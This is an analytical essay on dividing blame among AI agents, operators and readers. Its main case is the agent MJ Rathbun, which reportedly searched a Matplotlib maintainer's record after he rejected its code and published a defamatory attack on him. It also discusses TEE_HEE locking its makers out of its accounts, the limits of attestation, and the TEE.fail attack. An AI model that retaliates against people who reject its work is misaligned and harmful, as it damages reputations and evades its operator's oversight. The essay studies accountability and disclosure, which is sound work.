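Defenders can also point out that blockchains keep public payment records. Unchained could see that Truth Terminal's wallet had received 1.9 million GOAT and sold none. In Yu and colleagues' sample, projects funded by token launches were easier for outsiders to inspect than projects that worked through customers' private wallets. Nobody could have calculated how unevenly the profits were distributed without these records.

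But a wallet's key, like a Moltbook API key, doesn't show whether a program or a person decided to use it. As Yu and colleagues point out, an agent's plug-in settings aren't public, so outsiders may not know whether it could trade. The records also don't show who owns an unnamed wallet, what people agreed in private messages, or which trades an operator blocked. An operator could fill some of these gaps by publishing the agent's logs next to its transactions, including the trades that a person proposed, changed or stopped.

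## Dividing credit and blame among agent, operator and audience

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. A post of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog, accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The agent, its operator and the readers who spread the post all played a part in what happened to Shambaugh. He investigated the case in unusual detail, which makes it a good test of whether anyone can divide the blame among them.

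### The attack and the operator's account

Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and set it aside as an exercise for new programmers. He wrote on his blog, The Shamblog, that describing the task took longer than changing the code would have. Matplotlib also required every new contribution to involve a person who understood the code. Its developers later decided that the gain depended too much on which machine ran the code, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

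A second post under the agent's name, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), describes the attack step by step under headings such as "Counterattack". After the rejection, the agent searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, the site where developers share and review code. It noted that Matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed improvement from him, while the agent's was 36%. It then wrote the attack, published it and linked to it from the rejected request. By the agent's account, two hours passed between the submission and the attack. It later published an apology but left the attack online.

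The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that The Shamblog quotes, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, on an isolated virtual machine, with models from several companies. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, set its own reminders and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment from another developer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

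The operator denies requesting the attack or reading it before publication, and says that the only response to the later complaints was "you should act more professional". One sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator almost certainly left out a "not", because the sentence sits between two denials. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also quotes an apology to Shambaugh that begins with "if".

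The operator also published a persona file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Its instructions included championing free speech, though its "only real rule" began "Don't be an asshole". The file didn't mention retaliation or include any instruction to ignore the model's safety training.

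### Shambaugh's three explanations

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, meaning that the operator did not request, review or approve the attack. He estimated a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person posed as an AI.

He listed evidence for each explanation, but much of it helps to rule out only the third:

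| Evidence | Does it separate an agent from a person posing as one? | Does it separate an unprompted attack from a directed one? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of continuous activity | Strongly | Hardly |
| Fast, AI-like writing | Partly | No |
| Combative persona file | Slightly | Somewhat, if genuine |
| Operator's denial | Slightly | Somewhat, if honest |
| No private message logs | No | Slightly, towards directed |
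| Late, anonymous confession | No | Hardly |
| Crypto coin | No | Hardly |

According to The Shamblog, the account was active on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours in. One person could hardly have kept this up by hand. But somebody could have sent a single instruction during that time, or written the attack in a separate chatbot window and uploaded it while the agent continued its usual work. Shambaugh similarly argued in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that the attack took only an hour or two, so somebody could have been steering the agent for part of the time, though not for all of it.

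The writing style is good evidence that a model wrote the attack, but it has the same limitation, because a model's prose looks much the same whether or not somebody asked for it. The attack had the lists, headings and uniform tone of AI text, while the operator's statement wandered and had spelling mistakes. The statement also used curly apostrophes where the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggests that the operator wrote it in a word processor.

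The persona file is more useful because it makes an unprompted attack easier to believe. An agent with a blog and instructions to push back might well respond to a rejection with an angry post. Shambaugh notes that the file matches one the agent had published, apart from some missing lines at the end. But the operator could upload to the agent's blog, so the two copies aren't independent.

Shambaugh treats the operator's coming forward as evidence that the agent acted on its own, and the six-day delay and the anonymity as evidence that the operator directed the attack. But an operator who hadn't ordered the attack would also have reason to hide if they were afraid of an angry crowd. The missing logs count slightly against the operator, because an innocent operator would benefit from publishing the messages sent that night.

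Somebody created a coin called RATHBUN one or two hours after the story began to spread on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Shambaugh thinks opportunists probably made it, and the timing fits. A coin that appeared before the attack would have been far more suspicious.

He also cites an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. This appears to be Li's figure for agents with irregular posting times, which is almost no evidence of how common impostors are.

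Others were more doubtful about the agent's independence. Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might make such an attack by itself, but pointed out that an operator could easily prompt one to do so while keeping full control. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent". A reader of Shambaugh's blog argued the attack differed too much in tone from the agent's other posts, and suspected an operator who identified with the character and took its rejection personally.

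Shambaugh's 5% estimate for a person acting without an agent therefore looks too high, if anything. He also considers an unprompted attack almost four times as likely as a directed one, but that judgment is much less certain because it rests mainly on the word of an anonymous operator and a file the operator supplied. An unprompted attack still seems more likely, because the file and the standing instruction to respond without asking are enough to explain the attack.

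#### Who wrote the persona file

Shambaugh divides the autonomous explanation into two versions. In one, the operator wrote a combative file and carelessly left the agent to act on it. In the other, the agent itself gradually made the file more combative, as OpenClaw's default instructions allow. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered the file.

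However, the free speech entry contains the misspelling "ammendment", and the opening line has "Your" for "You're". Language models rarely make these mistakes unless they are copying someone's text, so a person probably typed both lines. Other lines read more like a model's work. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote several lines and the agent added or changed others.

### Necessary causes and equal shares

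Suppose Shambaugh's main explanation is right, and the outcome in question is that thousands of people read an attack on him. The agent wrote the attack. The operator set up the agent, gave it a blog and let it publish without approval. The audience shared the post, which few people would otherwise have seen. If each of the three was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the whole outcome.

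The agent, operator and audience each score 100%, for a total of 300%, because each percentage measures how much of the outcome would disappear without that participant. These percentages don't have to add up to 100%, so they can't be treated as shares of responsibility.

The Shapley value, from the branch of economics that studies cooperation, does produce slices. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), its original purpose was to divide a surplus fairly among the producers who had created it together. Imagine the participants arriving one at a time. Each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds, and the Shapley value averages this credit over every possible order of arrival:

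share of participant i = (1 ÷ n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of what i adds on arrival

Three participants can arrive in six orders. If all three are necessary, nothing happens until the last one arrives, and that one gets all the credit:

| Order of arrival | Who completes the outcome |
|---|---|
| Agent, operator, audience | Audience |
| Operator, agent, audience | Audience |
| Agent, audience, operator | Operator |
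| Audience, agent, operator | Operator |
| Operator, audience, agent | Agent |
| Audience, operator, agent | Agent |

Each participant comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses this method to divide a group's blame among its members, and reports that it is the only method that satisfies a particular set of desirable properties. The standard properties include that the shares add up to the total, interchangeable participants get equal shares, and someone who never makes a difference gets nothing.

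The result depends on what each participant could have done without the others. Suppose instead that the operator wanted to attack Shambaugh and would have typed the post by hand without an agent. The agent then makes no difference in any order, so its share is zero, and the operator and the audience get half each. If the operator wanted the attack but wouldn't have bothered to research and write it alone, the agent is necessary again and each share returns to a third. We can't tell from the calculation which case is true.

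Necessity is also too strict a test for language models, which may respond differently to the same events on another run. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility in settings where actions only change the chances of an outcome. Suppose an agent with OpenClaw's default persona file would attack after 1% of rejections, and an agent with MJ Rathbun's file after 10%. If MJ Rathbun's file never prevents an attack, it accounts for nine of every ten attacks by agents that have it, but nobody could tell whether a particular attack would have happened with the default file too.

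### Why causal shares don't settle blame

Shambaugh's own decision was also necessary, since the agent would have had nothing to complain about if he had accepted the code. Counting him gives each of the four participants a quarter of the share, so the victim gets as much as the operator. This is a fair description of the causes but an absurd way to divide blame, because Shambaugh followed a reasonable policy and couldn't have expected the agent's response.

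*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports general agreement that moral responsibility depends on intention and knowledge as well as causation. It warns that the Shapley value can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a shared task, which may not match people's intuitions. It also describes a longer list of factors, including a participant's role, what they could have foreseen and what they were capable of doing.

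On these grounds, most of the blame belongs to the operator, even if the operator didn't prompt the attack. The operator probably wrote at least part of the combative file, told the agent not to ask before responding, and kept it running for six days after the attack. A reasonable person might not have predicted this post, but could have foreseen that an agent with these instructions would eventually be rude to somebody in public. An operator who ordered the attack would be much more to blame, although the Shapley shares could be the same.

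If the agent rewrote the file itself, the operator is less to blame for the wording but not for the lack of supervision. The file included an instruction for the agent to inform its user of any changes. Either the agent did so and the operator took no action, or it didn't and the operator never checked.

The agent's account defended the operator in a GitHub comment, arguing that a boss who corrects an employee only after the damage "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand". This seems backwards, since a boss who set limits in advance has done more to prevent the harm. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against giving it much weight, partly because it also claimed that the agent had deployed itself.

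Readers also carried some responsibility, depending on what they knew. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. Someone who read only the agent's version and left an angry comment was careless rather than malicious. The technology site *Ars Technica* did separate damage by publishing AI-invented quotations as Shambaugh's. A named reporter took responsibility and apologised.

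#### When nobody can be held to account

Legal responsibility requires someone a court can reach, and nobody can sue or imprison the agent. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) checked the case against 20 conditions that make it impossible to hold anyone accountable for an AI system, and found 17 of them. OpenClaw's developers, the model providers, the plug-in developers and the operator all contributed to the system, and OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability. One expert interviewed for the paper compared an AI to a dog that bites someone, in which case the victim sues the owner.

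The comparison works only if somebody can find the owner. The agent MJ Rathbun had a name, a blog and a GitHub account, but its operator was unknown, so people could direct their anger only at the agent. Nguyen and colleagues are right that this pushed blame towards the agent, but they go too far when they write that the attack happened too fast for any human oversight to intervene. The operator could have required approval for every post, which would have kept the attack as a draft however quickly the agent wrote it.

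Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little to everyone else, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. He is right about the harm to a victim's reputation, but the degree of autonomy still affects the remedy. If operators are ordering attacks, the priority is to identify and punish those operators. If agents are producing attacks that nobody wanted, changes to default settings and approval rules would prevent more of them.

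### Lenat and Eurisko

People also disagree about how to divide credit. In 1981, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat won a tournament of *Trillion Credit Squadron*, a game in which players design fleets of warships on a fixed budget. He designed his fleet with Eurisko, a program that applied rules of thumb and could revise them.

Lenat left Eurisko running in his office each night and read the results in the morning, sometimes encouraging the most promising ideas and weeding out mistakes. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* quotes him as saying the credit should be "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko". He added that neither could have won alone, and that the program had come up with all the innovative designs.

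These statements are inconsistent under a Shapley division. If neither could have won alone, each should get half. For a 60/40 split, Lenat's chance of winning without Eurisko would have to be 20 percentage points higher than Eurisko's chance without him. He was evidently weighing something else, perhaps effort or the importance of his corrections. That is a legitimate way to give credit, but another person could judge the same mornings' work and choose 80/20.

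One commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* thinks even 40% of the credit is probably too much for Eurisko, because Lenat wanted to promote his software. Lenat did have that incentive, but it doesn't show whether he exaggerated, or by how much. A record of which designs Eurisko proposed and which Lenat discarded or changed would be much better evidence than either person's estimate.

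### Logs that credit each contribution

Some researchers now keep records of this kind. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that used X-rays to map how tiny rods pack together in a thin film. A lead agent passed on instructions, while others operated the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The experiments took more than 50 active hours, and the researchers kept every message.

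Afterwards, an automated audit searched the messages for ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. It credited each to the scientist or a particular agent, then linked ideas to the decisions, code changes and results that followed. Two AI raters judged most items independently, and a link counted only if at least two of three AI checkers accepted it.

The scientist's share of the work varied enormously with what the audit counted:

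| What the audit counted | Scientist's share across the three experiments |
|---|---:|
| Amount of text | Under 1% |
| Individual ideas | 20–21% |
| Decisions | 31–38% |
| Decisions about ideas that someone else had proposed | 51–55% |
| Messages whose main purpose was to offer an idea | 58–72% |

The second and last rows differ because the lead agent put many ideas in messages that were mainly about something else. In the third experiment, it wrote only 42 messages whose main purpose was an idea but proposed 283 ideas in total. A writer could quote the first row to call the experiment autonomous or the last row to credit the scientist. The fairest single figure is probably the one for decisions about other participants' ideas, because it measures how often the scientist had the final say over the agents' proposals.

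Corrections were even harder to assign to one participant. In between 59% and 68% of them, at least two participants were involved in making, noticing or fixing the error. In one case, the scientist set the smallest step between measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements still fell on a 0.05-millimetre grid, and another agent repaired the code.

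The audit is more reliable for totals than for individual credits. Human annotators accepted between 62% and 86% of the chains of linked events they checked, and they often disagreed about a message's main purpose. Luthra and colleagues studied only one scientist, one instrument and one agent platform, so their percentages may not apply elsewhere. But their method lets people who disagree about who proposed an idea look up the same message instead of comparing general impressions.

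In a log like this for MJ Rathbun, the operator would get credit for the final goal of improving scientific software, the blog, and the instruction to respond without asking, while the agent would get credit for most of the steps. The operator's share of the text would be tiny, because most of the messages were reportedly five to ten words long. Yet "you respond, dont ask me" may have mattered more than thousands of words of the agent's output. The public record does not include the entry of most interest, the first proposal to write about Shambaugh.

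### What would change the odds

The messages the agent received before the attack would be the most useful evidence. An instruction to write about Shambaugh would nearly settle the matter. A complete record without one would be almost as informative, as long as outsiders could confirm that nobody had edited it. The operator used models from several companies so that no single company would see everything the agent did. But any instruction in the agent's conversation would have gone to whichever model wrote the attack, so the company providing that model might have a copy.

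A tester could also rerun the agent, giving copies of it the same persona file, model, blog and rejection, and count how many attack the maintainer. The operator would have to disclose which model was in use that night. If attacks were a tenth as common as Shambaugh assumed, the autonomous explanation would become a tenth as likely relative to the other two. The tester would need about 300 runs without an attack to be fairly sure the true rate was below 1%.

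Payment records could reveal a motive. If they showed that the operator bought RATHBUN before the story spread, a planned stunt would become more likely, though not certain, because an operator who discovered an unprompted attack might also try to profit from it.

The table below shows how each piece of evidence would separately change Shambaugh's odds. The calculations are based on the assumptions that a clean message record would turn up in 90% of autonomous cases, 5% of directed cases and no cases without an agent, and that an early purchase of the coin is five times as likely if a person was behind the attack.

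| Hypothetical evidence | Autonomous | Directed by the operator | Person posing as an AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (Shambaugh's odds) | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Verified messages contain no instruction | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Attacks are a tenth as common as he assumed | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| The operator bought the coin early | 38% | 50% | 13% |

The persona file's edit history, which Shambaugh requested before the operator came forward, would mainly help determine whether the operator or the agent added "Don't stand down", and so how much of the blame for the file belongs to the operator. It would hardly affect the 75% figure unless it showed that somebody had rewritten the file after the attack to make the story more convincing.

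Shambaugh also asked anyone claiming to own the agent to prove it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. This test is a good way to exclude impostors, but it can't rule out that the real operator posted the attack, because anyone who can post the key could also have posted the attack.

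## Proving that no person intervened

Anyone who holds an agent's passwords, like MJ Rathbun's operator, cannot prove that they never used them. A developer may promise to leave an agent's account alone, or even to forget the password, but Nous Research points out that nobody can check this, because people can't forget something on purpose. Followers learn very little from such a promise, since a dishonest operator can make it too.

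In October 2024, people from Nous Research and the crypto projects Teleport and Flashbots tried to use hardware, instead of a promise, to show that no person was intervening in their agent, TEE_HEE. The agent ran in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can prove which program it is running and keep secrets from the machine's owner. They wrote that Truth Terminal, by contrast, needed a person to paste its posts into X by hand.

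### How TEE_HEE took over its account

TEE_HEE's makers began with an email account and an X account, and knew both passwords. The program in the sealed processor then locked them out:

1. It asked for the email address and password, checked that the account had no recovery options, and changed the password to one it had generated itself.
2. It logged in to X and changed that password in the same way.
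3. It linked the X account to the locked email account and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
4. It obtained an access code that let it read, post and handle direct messages without using the website.
5. It posted every 30 minutes.
6. Seven days after launch, it was due to print the login details to a log, so that its makers could recover the account.

The email account had to be secured first, because anyone who can read its messages can reset the X password. Open sessions also mattered, because someone with a phone that is already logged in doesn't need the new password. The email provider could presumably still have intercepted a reset message, and X could have done anything with the account, but neither had an obvious reason to.

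Remote attestation gave outsiders evidence that the program had done all this. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes it as a proof that a program is running as expected, for people who can't inspect the machine. Right after the password change, the processor signed a statement with a key that traces back to its manufacturer, Intel. The statement contained the X account's name and a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single line.

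To check the statement, a reader inspects the published source code, builds the program and compares its fingerprint with the one in the statement. The program requests a statement naming the account only after it has taken over the account, so a match shows that the makers were locked out. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of this evidence depends on the chip's design, an up-to-date record of the approved software and trust in the manufacturer.

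It also depends on somebody doing the comparison, because a signed statement is worth little more than a promise to followers who neither check nor hear from someone who has. Nous Research's post has "TODO" in place of the locations of the signed statement, the packaged program and the virtual machine, though it ends with a link to the fingerprint.

### What the signed statement proves

| Possible human influence | Did TEE_HEE's design rule it out? |
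|---|---|
| Makers write, replace or delete posts after launch | Yes, for seven days |
| Makers choose among drafts during the run | Yes, if the code posts without waiting for approval |
| Makers shape the prompt and memory before launch | No, but readers can inspect whatever the makers published |
| Strangers prompt the agent | No |
| The model provider changes a reply | No |
| Makers launch several agents and promote one | No |
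| Makers choose the agent's goal | No |

Phala, which makes the framework TEE_HEE ran on, dates the launch to 29 October. From 5 November, a person could therefore have posted from the account again, and the old signed statement would still have looked valid. Anyone who shares a TEE_HEE post as proof of independence needs to include its date.

The language model was outside the sealed processor. The program sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models, and Nous Research acknowledges trusting OpenRouter to handle them faithfully. Somebody there could have rewritten a reply or substituted another model without affecting the signed statement, though nothing suggests that anyone did. *VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that none of the three main kinds of proof, including sealed processors, is sufficient for agents that call an outside model. *AI Identity* (2026)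 describes a technique for proving which model produced an output, which would solve part of this problem.

The audience could also influence TEE_HEE if the program, which had permission to read other users' posts and messages, put any of them into its prompt. A coin called TEE also appeared. Phala writes that neither the agent nor its creators made it, but TEE's holders had the same reason to prompt TEE_HEE as GOAT's holders had to prompt Truth Terminal.

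A signed statement covers only one agent. A team could launch ten sealed agents and promote the funniest, which would have much the same effect as picking one draft out of ten. There is no sign that TEE_HEE's makers did this, but they could have ruled it out by announcing the account's name before launch.

An operator may not have interfered even if they can't prove it, so Nous Research goes too far in arguing that an AI without this kind of proof is "not an agent, it's just a sophisticated puppet". TEE_HEE posted every half hour because its makers had programmed it to. Its design is good evidence that it ran unsupervised, but doesn't show whether it chose its own goal.

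In 2025, research on an attack called TEE.fail weakened trust in these chips. The attack uses a small device placed between a memory chip and its socket. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats such physical attacks as out of scope, but Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to resist.

### Publishing the instructions

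Most operators won't go to this much trouble, but they can offer evidence that takes less work to produce. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) explains why outsiders need evidence beyond the posts. For any post that an agent writes unprompted, an operator could have produced the same text at the same time with a private instruction. Better detection software wouldn't help, because the two posts would be identical.

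This shows that outsiders can't be certain, but it doesn't make the two explanations equally likely. An operator could have privately ordered each of an agent's 500 dull replies about error messages, but it's unlikely that anyone would spend a week doing that.

*Behind the Prompt* accepts a fast response as one kind of partial evidence that no person intervened. If an agent responds to an unpredictable event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, it probably acted without one. A slow response doesn't show whether a person intervened. A fast response to an earthquake makes it unlikely that anyone gave an instruction about that particular earthquake, but the operator may have told the agent a month earlier to comment on every earthquake.

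The argument depends on the instructions being private, so an obvious first step is to publish the persona file and system prompt. Readers then have to trust that the agent used those files. An operator can make this easier to check by posting a cryptographic hash of the files before the run and releasing the files afterwards. That would expose later edits, but not a second, secret set of instructions.

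### Logs, fixed rules and reruns

A log with timestamps can reveal prompts that aren't in the persona file. Li had to guess at human prompting from irregular posting times, but a reader with a full log could look up the message that came just before a post. The log should also match the account's posts. If a post appears on X but not in the log, somebody may have typed it by hand.

*AI Identity* describes tamper-evident logs for recording what agents do and which credentials they use. In a common design, each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. An operator who publishes the latest fingerprint every night can't quietly rewrite that day's entries later. But the operator can still leave things out, for example by editing the agent's memory in a program that the log doesn't cover.

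Before a run starts, operators can also publish their rules for intervening. For instance, they might allow themselves to restart a crashed agent but not to suggest a topic. Without such rules, they may be tempted to decide afterwards that a useful hint was only maintenance.

Google DeepMind came close to this standard in February 2026 with Aletheia, an agent for mathematical research. Aletheia tried FirstProof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own work but not yet published. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that the team pasted in the problems unchanged and passed Aletheia's answers through a checking prompt chosen beforehand, so nobody had to edit even the formatting. The paper also reports that OpenAI acknowledged using human guidance on the same problems but did not disclose what it was.

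DeepMind competes with OpenAI, but its procedure is clear enough to make Aletheia's result easier to interpret. If the team had posted the checking prompt publicly before the problems came out, outsiders could have confirmed that the prompt hadn't been changed.

The team also published the results of both runs. Most of the experts consulted judged that Aletheia had solved six problems, but this counts the better of two answers to each problem. One run solved four and the other five. Someone who saw only the six best answers would have overestimated what a single run could do.

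If other people independently rerun an agent from its published files and get similar behaviour, the agent can evidently behave that way without secret help. They still can't tell whether it had help the first time. Some results are also hard to replicate fairly, because once a solution to a mathematical problem is online, an agent with internet access may find it rather than work it out.

### Puzzles meant to keep people out

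Some sites use puzzles that are supposed to admit agents and exclude people. Moltbook's puzzle is a simple arithmetic problem, such as 23 times 5, set in a story about lobsters that is written with random capitals and punctuation. *moltbook-verify*, the PyPI page for a program that solves these puzzles automatically, points out that a person can read the text in seconds, while small models often can't. The puzzle may therefore exclude some of the agents it is meant to admit, and it didn't stop the spam.

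In *aCAPTCHA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined five other tests of this type and concluded that a ten-line script could pass any of them without a language model. They propose a harder test with three linked passages of technical text, a question about each and a strict time limit. People read about 238 words a minute, so a 500-word passage would take them around two minutes, while a model can process it within a second. A 20-second limit would exclude almost anyone working unaided.

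However, Xu and colleagues concede that they can't exclude a person with good enough tools. Passing the test also doesn't show who wrote the next post. An owner can type the post, let an agent solve the puzzle and submit the post under the agent's name. In its review of a similar test, ClawHub reasonably advises treating the results as "playful or advisory".

### Standards for disclosure

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, using the same 45 fields for each. These include when a user has to approve an action, whether the user can monitor the agent and how to stop it. Only ten agents provided detailed records of their actions along with visible reasoning. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, though developers may have safeguards that they don't describe publicly.

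The index covers what the software allows rather than what somebody did during a particular run, so it is more useful for choosing a product than for checking a story about one agent. It reports that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. This disclosure helps people recognise AI, but readers of Moltbook also need to know when a person is posing as an agent.

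Feng and colleagues at DeepMind propose "human-AI interaction cards" for mathematics, which are closer to what these readers need. Each card lists the main exchanges behind one paper and links to the raw prompts and outputs. One card has just five entries. A person asked for a proof of an inequality, and a Gemini model solved it. The person then posed a harder version, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and people worked out the details and devised some simpler proofs of their own.

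The DeepMind team also grades results as primarily human, collaborative or essentially autonomous. One paper was graded essentially autonomous even though people posed its questions and wrote the final text. The grade therefore reflects who did the mathematics, not who chose the goal, so quoting it without the card would be misleading.

A card can also omit how many attempts failed. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions, and of the 200 that experts could mark as right or wrong, 13 correctly answered the intended question. Nine of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. These figures are a poor guide to what current models can do, but they show why the number of attempts matters, since a card for one of the 13 successes would not mention the other 687 problems.

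Feng and colleagues warn that mathematicians now have a reason to overstate AI's part in their work, because doing so attracts publicity. Publishing the raw prompts makes this harder, since readers can see which ideas the prompts already contained.

### A reporting checklist

A project that sells a token by promoting its agent as independent should publish all of the items below, but a hobbyist with a joke account doesn't need to.

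| What to publish | Influence it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Persona file, system prompt and starting memory, with their edit history | Advance instructions, including any suggested goal |
| Dated copies of the site instructions the agent fetched | Platform instructions |
| Every message the agent received, with times and senders | Prompting by the operator or audience |
| Rules for intervening, posted before the run, and a log of every repair, hint and new tool | Help during the run |
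| Number of runs and drafts, including rejected and deleted ones | Curation |
| Every approval, edit and refusal | An operator acting as editor |
| Who held the passwords and keys, and when, with a signed statement if one exists | Impersonation |
| Model version and provider | Model defaults mistaken for choices, or substitution by the provider |
| A link to the full thread beside any screenshot | Leading questions and selective amplification |
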